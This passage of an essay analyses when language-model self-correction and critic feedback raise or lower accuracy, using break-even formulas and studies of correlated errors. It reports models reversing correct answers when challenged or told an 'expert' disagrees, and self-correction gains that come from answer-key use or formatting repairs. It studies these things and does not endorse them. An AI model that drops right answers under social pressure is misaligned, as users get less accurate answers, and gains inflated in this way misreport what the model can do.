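An author and a critic can also share mistakes, which makes the critic's objections weaker evidence. A critic might catch 80% of other models' errors and flag 5% of their right answers, so that it is 16 times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one. If the author is right 90% of the time, an objection should then lower the odds that its answer is right from 9:1 to 0.56:1. But if the critic shares many of this author's mistakes, it might catch only 30% of them while still flagging 5% of the right answers. The ratio is then 6, and the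 odds after an objection are still 1.5:1 in the answer's favour. Out of 1,000 yes/no answers, flipping those that the critic flags would gain 35 right answers in the first case and lose 15 in the second. Flipping helps only if the critic judges this author's answers correctly more than 90% of the time, and it does so 93.5% of the time in the first case and 88.5% in the second.

Asking the same critic again adds little for the same reason. Say that a second 80% verdict copies the first with probability ρ and is otherwise independent, which makes ρ the correlation between their errors. If both verdicts object, the odds for the 90% author's answer are

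2.25 × (0.2 + 0.8ρ)/(0.8 + 0.2ρ)

| Correlation between the critics' errors | Odds that the answer is right after two objections |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 0.56 to 1 |
| 0.07 | 0.71 to 1 |
| 0.22 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.39 | 1.31 to 1 |
| 0.56 | 1.60 to 1 |
| 0.90 | 2.11 to 1 |
| 1 (the same verdict twice) | 2.25 to 1 |

Once the correlation passes about 0.22, the two critics can no longer overturn the answer. Several measured correlations between language models are well above that.

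### How much language models' errors overlap

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

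Some of this overlap may have causes other than similarities between the models. Some wrong options are more tempting than others. And if the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong, which could partly explain why accurate models seem to share more errors.

The overlap in models' errors affects critics directly. Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, and each judge marked an answer right if it matched its own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they approved shared mistakes. They underrated more accurate models because they sometimes marked right answers wrong.

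Newer studies find that combining models helps less than independence would suggest. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes using a formula from survey statistics. For k judges with average error correlation φ, it is

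k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

This gives 2.18 effective votes for the nine judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that above about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of that gap. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli counts an answer as right if it matches the majority of 100 human annotators, and people disagreed about many of the items, so some answers counted as shared errors may be reasonable readings.

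*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even more overlap. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The study also emphasizes that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. This is little evidence that the group had knowledge it couldn't use, because 15 models guessing at random on four-option questions would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

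### Does a critic from another family do better?

Checking by another model usually, though not always, helps more than self-checking. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and estimated how much accuracy would rise if a model kept producing answers until a checker accepted one. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in a different family. Checkers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, perhaps because they had already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but only 1–2% of Llama 3's.

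*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that models favour their own wrong answers, beyond any general leniency towards wrong answers. It had six models judge the same 20,394 wrong answers, some of them their own, to questions about medical images, which made it possible to tell this favouritism apart from general leniency.

In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, the errors of judges from the same model family had an average correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families. The panel's 21 judges, many of them the same model with a different prompt, were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Adding a judge with a new prompt contributed little compared with adding one from a new model family.

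Among the strongest models, choosing a critic from a different company may not make its errors more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Across six leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's three Gemini models.

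Errors overlapped far less between those leading models and small open-weight ones, with a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were right just 66% of the time, so a vote from one should get a weight of about 0.66, compared with 2.44 for a model that is right 92% of the time. A simple majority vote counts them equally. On that benchmark, a panel of all 11 models scored 91.5%, below the 93.3% of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On the other benchmark, where the leading models were much less accurate, the full panel did better than those three, scoring 71.3% to their 68.0%.

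A critic therefore needs to be accurate and to differ from the model that wrote the answer. Whether the two models belong to the same family is only a rough guide to how different they are. Measuring s and f on the answering model's answers accounts for both accuracy and difference.

### Accuracy or prestige?

In the examples so far, a program weighed the objection, but in most self-correction systems the model reads it and decides whether to change its answer. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) tested how models make that decision. They gave five models 1,989 yes/no questions about medical abstracts, scientific claims and contracts, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. After a model answered, they tried three follow-ups separately: asking it to reconsider, telling it that another assistant had given the opposite answer, and telling it the same thing while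 adding that the assistant specialised in the field. The other assistant gave no reasons. Tang and Lin later tested four newer models on 250 questions with a different prompt.

The table shows what happened when the "expert" disagreed. On yes/no questions, the two reversal rates are the correction rate c and the corruption rate γ.

| Model | Initial accuracy | Wrong answers reversed (c) | Right answers reversed (γ) | c/γ | Needed | Change (points) |
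| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 28.2% | 16.9% | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 26.1% | 23.3% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 22.6% | 10.2% | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 62.0% | 15.5% | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.7% | 65.6% | 11.4% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.2% | 22.2% | 12.6% | 1.8 | 8.3 | −8.8 |
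| Grok-4.5 | 90.0% | 16.0% | 7.1% | 2.3 | 9.0 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89.8% | 13.0% | 4.4% | 2.9 | 8.8 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 14.8% | 1.4% | 11.0 | 8.3 | +0.4 |

Only Claude Opus 4.8 met the break-even ratio, by rarely changing its answers. It corrected four wrong answers and made three correct ones wrong, which is not evidence of a real gain.

These losses are weak evidence of what a real critic would do, because the "expert" contradicted every answer, right or wrong. That made s and f both 1, so the objection carried no information. A critic that objected mainly to wrong answers would do less damage. The models could not detect that the expert always disagreed, and as Tang and Lin acknowledge, giving an expert's opinion extra weight can be rational.

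The expert label did have an effect of its own. Compared with an anonymous objection, it raised the share of answers reversed by 2.6 to 6.9 points for four of the first five models. Its effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.2 points for GPT-4o-mini to a gain of 2.4 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which reversed fewer answers when the objector was an expert. In the cleanest comparison, the argument was identical and only the sentence describing its source changed. The label still raised reversals by 4.4 to 5.6 points for three older models and by an average of 2.0 points for the four newer ones.

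Models also respond to statements about the expert's reliability, and in the right direction. Claude Sonnet 4 reversed 7.8% of its answers when an expert disagreed, but 1.4% when the prompt added that the expert might be wrong. Grok-4.5's reversal rate fell from 8.0% to 4.0% with that warning, and rose to 12.0% when the prompt said the expert had answered similar questions correctly before. So prestige and stated reliability both affect how often models reverse their answers. The prompts never said how accurate the expert was, so this experiment can't show whether the models give reliability the right amount of weight.

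*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) gave two small models four-option questions with a suggested answer, and told them how often its source was right. By Bayes' rule, raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should raise the log-odds of the suggested answer by 5.89. It raised them by 1.46 for Qwen 3.5 2B and 0.40 for Gemma 4 E2B. Both models moved towards the suggestion even when told that the source was never right. In another test, "my dog thinks the answer is" raised the log-odds by at least 2, which is about the increase that a source with 71% accuracy would justify. These models have only about 2 billion parameters, and they saw the suggestion before answering, so larger models may weigh objections to their own answers better.

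A model can also give too little weight to its own first answer. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that on arithmetic problems, models gave their initial leanings only 20–65% of the weight that Bayes' rule requires. At 40%, an answer with a 90% chance of being right would have a weight of 0.88 instead of 2.20, so a single objection from an 80%-accurate critic, which has a weight of 1.39, would wrongly overturn it. Models were also more likely to adopt a wrong suggestion if it was a mistake they were already prone to make, which is the kind a similar critic would suggest. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found a more mixed pattern in which models tended to keep their first choices but also gave opposing advice too much weight compared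 with advice that agreed with them.

Better checking won't necessarily fix this. Kawada and Kellis found that, on logic problems, models adopted 93–100% of the wrong suggestions they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. Tang and Lin had some success telling models to revise only if the excerpt itself supported the change. Across three models, this instruction cut spoiled answers from 171 to 76, while corrections rose slightly, from 39 to 45. It helped less when the objector gave an argument.

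Since models don't follow Bayes' rule, the accuracy that a source needs depends on how the model actually responds to it. Kawada and Kellis give a simple way to calculate this. Let G be the model's accuracy on its own, P₊ its accuracy after a right suggestion, and P₋ its accuracy after a wrong one. A source that is right with probability r gives an overall accuracy of rP₊ + (1 − r)P₋, so if right suggestions help more than wrong ones, consulting it pays when

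r > (G − P₋)/(P₊ − P₋)

For example, if a model is right 90% of the time on its own, 98% after a right suggestion and 60% after a wrong one, the source of the suggestions must be right more than 79% of the time to improve the model's accuracy. If the model were right 80% of the time after a wrong suggestion instead of 60%, a source that was right 56% of the time would be enough.

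## Do models clear the threshold with no outside help?

Models sometimes clear the threshold without outside help. Revising can raise a model's accuracy if many of its first answers are wrong, or if the task makes an answer much easier to check than to find. Models that already get more than about 90% right have mostly lost a little accuracy or gained almost none. Some of the largest published gains occurred because the scoring program could read the revised answer but not the first one.

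### How GPT-4 lost eight answers

Self-correction looked promising in early 2023. Self-Refine raised a model's score from 44% to 67% on a task where the model writes a passage using a list of required concepts. Another method, RCI, added about 7 points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonSenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life.

When Huang and colleagues examined these results, most of the improvement disappeared. RCI had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so it never revised a right answer. The table shows accuracy without the key, and also with it for the two models they tested both ways.

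| Model and task | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | With the answer key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | – |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | – |

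On CommonSenseQA, random guessing would have done nearly as well as GPT-3.5 did with the answer key. Replacing each wrong answer with a random untried option would have fixed half of the errors in two rounds and brought accuracy to 87.9%. Without the key, one round of revision halved GPT-3.5's accuracy. Huang and colleagues attribute this drop to wrong options that sound relevant, combined with a prompt that biases the model towards changing its answer.

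More neutral prompts lowered accuracy less, but none raised it. With three different wordings, GPT-4 Turbo lost between 0.5 and 3.5 points on GSM8K in the first round, and Llama-2 lost between 4 and 18.5.

On GSM8K, GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after self-correction. Reitich's bound is that it spoiled 8 to 17 right answers, depending on how many of its nine errors it fixed, which gives a corruption rate between 4.2% and 8.9%. Even if it had fixed all nine errors, it would have needed a corruption rate of no more than 4.7% to break even.

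In the run with the answer key, GPT-4 rose from 191 to 195 right answers, so it fixed exactly four errors. If it also fixed four without the key, it must have changed 12 right answers to wrong ones, three times as many as would have left its score unchanged.

This sample alone is fairly weak evidence. If revision were as likely to fix an answer as to spoil it, a split as uneven as 8 to 0 would occur less than 1% of the time, but one as uneven as 17 to 9 would occur about 17% of the time. Accuracy fell for all four models on both GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, which is stronger evidence.

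Self-Refine's gain had a different problem. The requirement that the passage include every concept was clearer in the revision instructions than in the first prompt. In a rerun with the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and revision lowered that to 75.1%.

They also asked whether critique is a good use of the extra computation. In one method, several copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers. With nine responses per question, this scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%. So a method can beat a single answer and still be less accurate than voting over the same number of responses.

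### Asking "Are you sure?"

A model may be better at recognising its wrong answers than these losses suggest. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, held 67,640 short conversations with ten models. Each model answered a classification question, such as whether a summary was consistent with its source, and then responded to a challenge. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and their accuracy fell by 17%.

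All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, so it had some ability to tell which answers were wrong. But because it started at 88.4% accuracy, it had to correct wrong answers at 7.6 times the rate it spoiled right ones to break even. Its ratio was at most 2.9, since some of the wrong answers it changed may still have been wrong, and its accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

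The average overstates the harm from reconsidering alone, because three of the five challenges expressed or reported disagreement, which a model might reasonably treat as new information. "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 22.9 points, while a plain "Are you sure?" lowered it by 8.1. The models' first answers were also typically about ten words long, so they did little visible reasoning before the challenge.

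A 2024 review by Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that a model could correct itself on general tasks using only feedback from a prompted model. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those where the answer breaks into parts that the model can check separately. Self-correction also worked with reliable outside feedback or large-scale training.

Much of their criticism concerns experimental design. They reject results that depend on the answer key, and they call a comparison unfair if the first answer isn't the best the model could have given with the same instructions and tools. Even a fair test of whether a model can improve its own answer doesn't show that self-correction beats other methods. Showing that requires comparing it with strong alternatives such as majority voting, which many papers didn't do.

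These are good objections, but they don't show that self-correction can't work. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues later looked for the causes of the failures in ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek models. They reported that models waver between answers and give too much weight to the latest prompt.

### A boundary at 0.5%, and a model that ignored it

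Results from 2026 are more mixed. Liu and Meng tested seven models on GSM8K, competition maths and StrategyQA, which contains yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning. With self-correction, o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini broke even. GPT-5 lost 1.8 points, and the other three models also lost accuracy. The models that avoided losses all had corruption rates below about 0.5%, a level Liu and Meng describe as a sharp boundary between helpful and harmful self-correction.

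GPT-4o-mini had a corruption rate of 2% and lost 6.2 points. A single round at that rate can't lower the score by more than 2 points, so the loss must have built up over several rounds. A prompt that cut the rate to zero also removed the loss.

A much larger comparison seems to contradict the boundary. Zhang tested 29 open models on up to three benchmarks, for 82 model-benchmark pairs. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a description of correlations. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K even though revision made 19.1% of its right answers wrong, nearly 40 times the supposed limit.

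Both findings can be true because the break-even corruption rate depends on initial accuracy. Revision breaks even when

γ = c × (1 − p)/p

The table works this out for a model that corrects 10% of its errors and for one that corrects 35%, as Llama-3.1-8B did.

| Initial accuracy | Break-even γ if c = 10% | Break-even γ if c = 35% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17.4% | 47% | none (above 100%) |
| 50% | 10% | 35% |
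| 80% | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| 95% | 0.53% | 1.8% |
| 99% | 0.10% | 0.35% |

We'd therefore expect a limit of about 0.5% for a model that starts at 95% accuracy and corrects a tenth of its errors, but not for language models in general. The same limit would be too high for a model that starts at 99%, and at 50% it would rule out many revision steps that help.

Llama-3.1-8B fixed so many errors that it would have gained accuracy at any corruption rate. It started with 230 right answers out of 1,319, fixed 381 wrong ones and changed 44 right ones to wrong. Even if it had changed all 230 to wrong, it would have finished with 151 more right answers than it started with.

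Zhang gives full counts for six combinations of model and task. From these we can calculate c/(c + γ), the accuracy that repeated revision approaches in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* if both rates stay constant. Revision helps only if a model's initial accuracy is below this limit.

| Model and task | Initial accuracy | c | γ | c/(c + γ) | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
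| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 93.6% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 86.5% | −1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 64.6% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92.0% | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | 92.3% | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 26.5% | 3.4% | 88.6% | +7.3 |

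Llama-3.1-70B is the only model here that started above its limit and the only one that lost accuracy. The two must occur together because the limit is the break-even condition in another form. All six corruption rates are well above 0.5%.

The limits themselves are less reliable as forecasts, especially on Corr2Cause. None of the 26 models scored above 85.3% on it, before or after revision. Three started at exactly 84.77%, which suggests they gave the same answer to every question and that this answer is right about 85% of the time. A model that starts well below that level can improve just by giving the common answer more often. Qwen3-Coder-30B's jump from 56.1% to 83.7% may be an example. The prompt told models to correct their answer if the premise didn't justify it, which probably favours "no".

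Most of the other changes were small. On BoolQ, no model gained more than 1.7 points, and 12 of the 20 losses were below one point. On GSM8K, 17 of the 28 models moved by less than a point in either direction. Four of the five gains above 3 points came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which write out long chains of reasoning. Zhang checked only one reasoning-model run on GSM8K record by record, and about half of its first attempts hit the length limit before the reasoning was finished. A second pass gives such a model more room to reason, so some of the gain may come from the extra room rather than from spotting mistakes.

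### Can a model learn anything from its own critique?

Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct an answer didn't give the right one first. Asking the model to review its answer adds no new facts about the question, so it may only lead the model to replace its best answer with a worse one.

*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) turns a similar idea into a bound from information theory. Suppose the blind spots that cause a model's mistakes also determine what it overlooks in review. Let C be whether the answer is right, Z the state of those shared blind spots, and V₁ to Vₖ the verdicts from k rounds of critique. If the verdicts depend on C only through Z, then

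I(C; V₁, …, Vₖ) ≤ I(C; Z)

where I is the amount of information that one quantity gives about another. However many times the model reviews its answer, it can't learn more than its blind spots let through. This fits what Samanta and colleagues saw when they collected nine verdicts from the same model and gained almost nothing from a majority vote.

The bound still allows the first critique to be useful, because I(C; Z) can be well above zero. A critique can also help without adding new information. The answer to a maths problem already follows from the problem, so solving it doesn't add information in this sense either. A second pass adds computation, and computation spent on checking may achieve more than the same amount spent on solving.

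Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems are a clear case where an answer is easier to check than to find. The task is to set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. With 20 variables there are about a million possible settings, but checking any one of them takes a single pass through the formula.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested five models on SAT problems and reported that revision removed about 66% of their errors on average. The rates below are calculated from its counts of changed answers.

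| Model | Initial accuracy | c | γ | Break-even γ | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 50% | 6.1% | 94% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 58% | 0.7% | 37% | 82.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 24% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 68% | 0.5% | 18% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | 3.1% | 100% |

All five models beat the threshold by a wide margin. Claude Haiku's results suggest that it could identify which answers to keep and didn't simply benefit from a second try. Revision fixed 74% of its errors and spoiled none of its right answers. If every problem were equally hard, a fresh attempt would have fixed about the same share of errors but spoiled about 24% of the right answers. This comparison is rough because some problems are harder than others.

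On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, the same models' self-correction looks much more like answering again than finding mistakes. Claude Haiku rose from 11.0% to 13.5% on the multiple-choice questions, a gain that wasn't statistically significant. It corrected 12% of its wrong answers and overturned 77% of its right ones. DeepSeek rose from 13.5% to 20.0% while overturning 63% of its right answers. Accuracy rose only because the models had so few right answers to lose.

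Ease of checking also seems to matter within a single benchmark. Two other models rated how easy it was to verify answers to each task in BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Tasks with higher ratings tended to show larger gains (rank correlation 0.65). The amount of reasoning a task needed also predicted gains, though less strongly (0.54). Tasks that scored low on both, such as recommending films, showed little gain or a loss. The ratings came from language models, so they're only a rough guide.

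Models can struggle to check answers even when the task is easy to check in principle. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on formal problems such as colouring a graph so that no two connected points share a colour. A short program can verify a colouring with certainty, but GPT-4 couldn't do so reliably, and it often performed worse with self-critique than when it answered once. Its performance improved a lot with a correct outside checker. The newer models' success on SAT suggests that some of them can now do this kind of checking accurately, although the two studies used different problems.

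Models partly succeed at picking out their own correct answers in competition maths. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain sampled eight answers to each of 86 AIME problems and asked the model to choose the best. At least one of GPT-5.4-mini's eight answers was right on 54.7% of problems, but it picked a right one on only 41.9%. By Jain's measure, it recovered 36% of the improvement available from sampling, while Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. If the baseline for that improvement is a typical single answer, GPT-5.4-mini's single answers were right about 35% of the time, and its own judgment added about 7 points.

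Jain stresses the large gap between producing a right answer and recognising it. But the same figures are evidence against the claim that a model's judgments of its own work carry no information. A model can also benefit more easily from choosing among eight answers than from revising one, because choosing doesn't put an already accurate answer at risk.

The claim holds up best when the model is missing a fact. If a model never learned a rare compound's formula, rereading its answer won't supply the formula. Polat and colleagues found that when a critic flagged errors in such answers without giving the correct value, catching more errors did not necessarily improve accuracy, because the model had nothing better to replace them with.

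### When a gain is only a formatting repair

A scoring program may be unable to read an answer because the model ran out of space before stating it or put it in the wrong format. To separate such failures from real changes of answer, Chen and colleagues sorted each pair of answers into four groups:

1. Both answers are readable. Any change in correctness reflects a change in the answer itself.
2. Only the revised answer is readable. If it's right, the score rises.
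3. Only the first answer is readable. If it was right, the score falls.
4. Neither is readable, so the score doesn't change.

The total change in accuracy is the sum of the changes in the first three groups. The table combines the two groups in which readability changed. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, MATH has competition problems, TriviaQA has short factual questions, and ARC has school science questions.

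| Model and task | Total change (points) | Both answers readable | Readability changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MATH | +10.3 | 0.0 | +10.3 |
| Hy3, MMLU | +27.5 | 0.0 | +27.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, ARC | −4.0 | −4.7 | +0.7 |

Nearly all the large gains came from answers that became readable. Among answers that were readable both times, models with 4 to 12 billion parameters rarely changed anything except on TriviaQA, where they made modest real gains, and in code, where their changes mostly made little difference. The two smallest models changed their answers more often, usually for the worse. Qwen3.5-2B gained 8 points on MMLU even though the quality of its answers fell slightly.

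This sorting can't show whether a model had already reached the right conclusion when its first answer broke off early. To test this, Chen and colleagues kept the text of the model's first answers and revisions, and forced the model to add a final answer to each in a valid format. In the eight cases where unreadable answers were common, this typically closed 71% of the gap between the total change and the change among readable answers. Qwen3.5-9B's gain on MMLU shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3. The remaining few points could be real improvement or could come from the extra prompt.

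A user may not care why an answer became readable, but there are ways to make it readable that take less computation than revision. When Qwen3.5-4B's first answers to GSM8K problems were unreadable, continuing them with "Therefore, my final answer is" produced the right answer 63.5% of the time. Two rounds of revision did so only about 19% of the time.

Formatting can also create false losses. With prompts that often caused answers to break off, Qwen3.5-2B lost 21.3 points on GSM8K, 12.3 of them because of unreadable answers. With better prompts and more space for answers, it lost only 1.7. Some of the losses in older studies may be exaggerated for the same reason. But Huang and colleagues added formatting instructions to their prompts to make scoring more precise, and their published examples include a right answer that GPT-3.5 replaced with a wrong one.

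### The model that began at 17.4%

Formatting could explain Llama-3.1-8B's 25.5-point gain. Its starting accuracy in Zhang's test was far below the 71.0% that Yang and colleagues measured for its predecessor, Llama3-8B. Qwen2.5-7B scored only 21.7% in Zhang's test, compared with 91.9% in Yang's. Something about Zhang's set-up clearly lowered the accuracy of first answers.

Unreadable answers are one possible cause, but they may not be the main one. In another of the GSM8K runs, OLMo-3-7B scored 40.4%, and only 18 of its 1,319 first answers were unreadable. That run allowed just 256 tokens per answer, which could stop a model from finishing its working or cause the scoring program to take an intermediate number as the answer. Zhang doesn't report how many of Llama-3.1-8B's first answers were unreadable, so we can't split its gain the way Chen and colleagues would.

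When Llama-3.1-8B revised its answers, it fixed 381 and spoiled 44. If the 44 losses were all reasoning errors, formatting would have to account for about 88% of the fixes (337 of 381) to cancel the gain in reasoning. Chen and colleagues saw shares that high in several of their tests.

Even if every fix was genuine, Llama-3.1-8B's gain wouldn't carry over to a set-up where it started with higher accuracy. If it started at 71% and kept the same correction and corruption rates, revision would lower its accuracy by about 3.4 points. A low start doesn't guarantee a gain either. In the same comparison, Gemma-3-12B fell from 17.8% to 5.8%, so revision changed at least two-thirds of its right answers to wrong ones.

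### Stronger models have less to gain

Unaided revision has only a small effect on recent models' accuracy, and results are mixed on whether it helps. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 80.9% to 82.3% on BBEH's open-ended tasks, where it corrected 9% of its errors and spoiled 0.5% of its right answers. It could have spoiled 2.2% before losing accuracy. On the multiple-choice tasks it gained only about one point, which could be chance. GPT-5 lost accuracy in Liu and Meng's experiments, but the benchmarks and prompts were different, so the comparison doesn't show that Gemini is the better critic.

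One likely reason for the small gains is that many newer models check their work while they write the first answer, so the remaining errors are ones they have already missed once. Chen and colleagues saw almost no further change in two very large models, Hy3 and Nemotron-3-Ultra. Across five combinations of model and task, revision produced no net gain or loss among answers that were readable both before and after revision. But unreadable answers were common in these tests, so the readable ones may not be typical.

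A highly accurate model also has few errors to fix, so even a low rate of false alarms can cancel the gains. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, a DeepSeek model got 470 of 500 difficult arithmetic problems right and, when asked to correct the other 30, fixed five. For unaided revision to raise accuracy on the whole set, the model would have to change fewer than five of the 470 right answers to wrong ones.

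## Is the harder part finding errors or repairing them?

Either can be harder, depending on the model and the task. If only the critic were perfect, revision would add (1 − p)R to accuracy, where R is the repair rate. If only the reviser were perfect, every flagged answer would end up right, which would add (1 − p)s, where s is the critic's sensitivity. The lower of R and s is therefore the tighter limit. In the hundred-answer example, R is 0.40 and s is 0.75. A perfect critic would raise accuracy from 80% to 88%, and a perfect reviser would raise it to 95%, so repair is the tighter limit.

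This comparison assumes that the errors a critic misses are as easy to repair as the ones it catches, which may not be true.

### Showing a model where it went wrong

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) argued early on, in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, that finding errors is the harder part. They had PaLM 2, a Google model, solve five kinds of puzzle step by step, and they recorded the first faulty step in each solution. GPT-4 was the best of five models at finding that step, but it gave the right location (or correctly reported no mistake) for only 52.9% of solutions. People without special expertise almost always agreed on the location.

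To test repair separately, they used a method called backtracking:

1. The model writes a solution, always choosing the most likely next word.
2. The method takes a location for the first mistake, either from the annotations or from a critic. If there is no mistake, the solution stands.
3. The model rewrites the step at that location with some randomness, making up to eight attempts to get a different step.
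4. The model continues from the new step to a new answer, again without randomness.

The model gets no information about what was wrong with the old step. The table gives the results with the true error locations and with random ones. The last two columns, calculated from the others, give the initial accuracy at which backtracking would neither raise nor lower accuracy.

| Task | Wrong answers repaired (true / random) | Right answers spoiled (true / random) | Break-even start, true locations | Break-even start, random locations |
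| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting words | 23.5% / 11.8% | 11.1% / 15.6% | 68% | 43% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% / 20.4% | 6.7% / 6.7% | 87% | 75% |
| Deducing an order from clues | 36.9% / 21.6% | 11.4% / 13.3% | 76% | 62% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% / 10.6% | 0% / 8.9% | 100% | 54% |
| Closing nested brackets | 18.1% / 5.2% | 6.8% / 15.9% | 73% | 24% |

Using the true location of the mistake roughly doubled the share of wrong answers that PaLM 2 repaired on four of the five tasks. Even then, it left between 56% and 82% of its wrong answers wrong, so the claim that models "can correct them" is generous.

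Revising at correctly located errors can spoil right answers, because a solution can contain a faulty step and still end in the right answer. In the task of deducing an order, at least 39 of the 45 right answers had a faulty step, so a critic that judged every step correctly would send nearly all of them back for revision.

Tyen and colleagues then tested how accurate a critic would have to be by simulating critics that gave the true error location a set percentage of the time and a wrong one otherwise. On most tasks, once the critic was about 60–70% accurate, correction repaired a larger share of the wrong answers than it spoiled of the right ones.

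The 60–70% requirement applies only to a model that starts at 50% accuracy, because it compares a percentage of the right answers with a percentage of the wrong ones, and these matter equally only if the two groups are the same size. In the sample, 85% of the answers were wrong, because the researchers wanted as many mistakes as possible to annotate. With so few right answers to lose, even choosing error locations at random would have raised accuracy on all five tasks.

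For an accurate model, the requirement can be impossible to meet. On the object-tracking task, true locations repaired 43.9% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones, so they stop helping at an initial accuracy of

0.439/(0.439 + 0.067) ≈ 87%

Tyen and colleagues give two examples. A model that started at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, and one that started at 99% would fall to 92.8%. The break-even point of 87% is rough, because the 6.7% represents only three spoiled answers out of 45. One spoiled answer would have put it at 95%, and five would have put it at 80%.

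### Confident at the moment of the mistake

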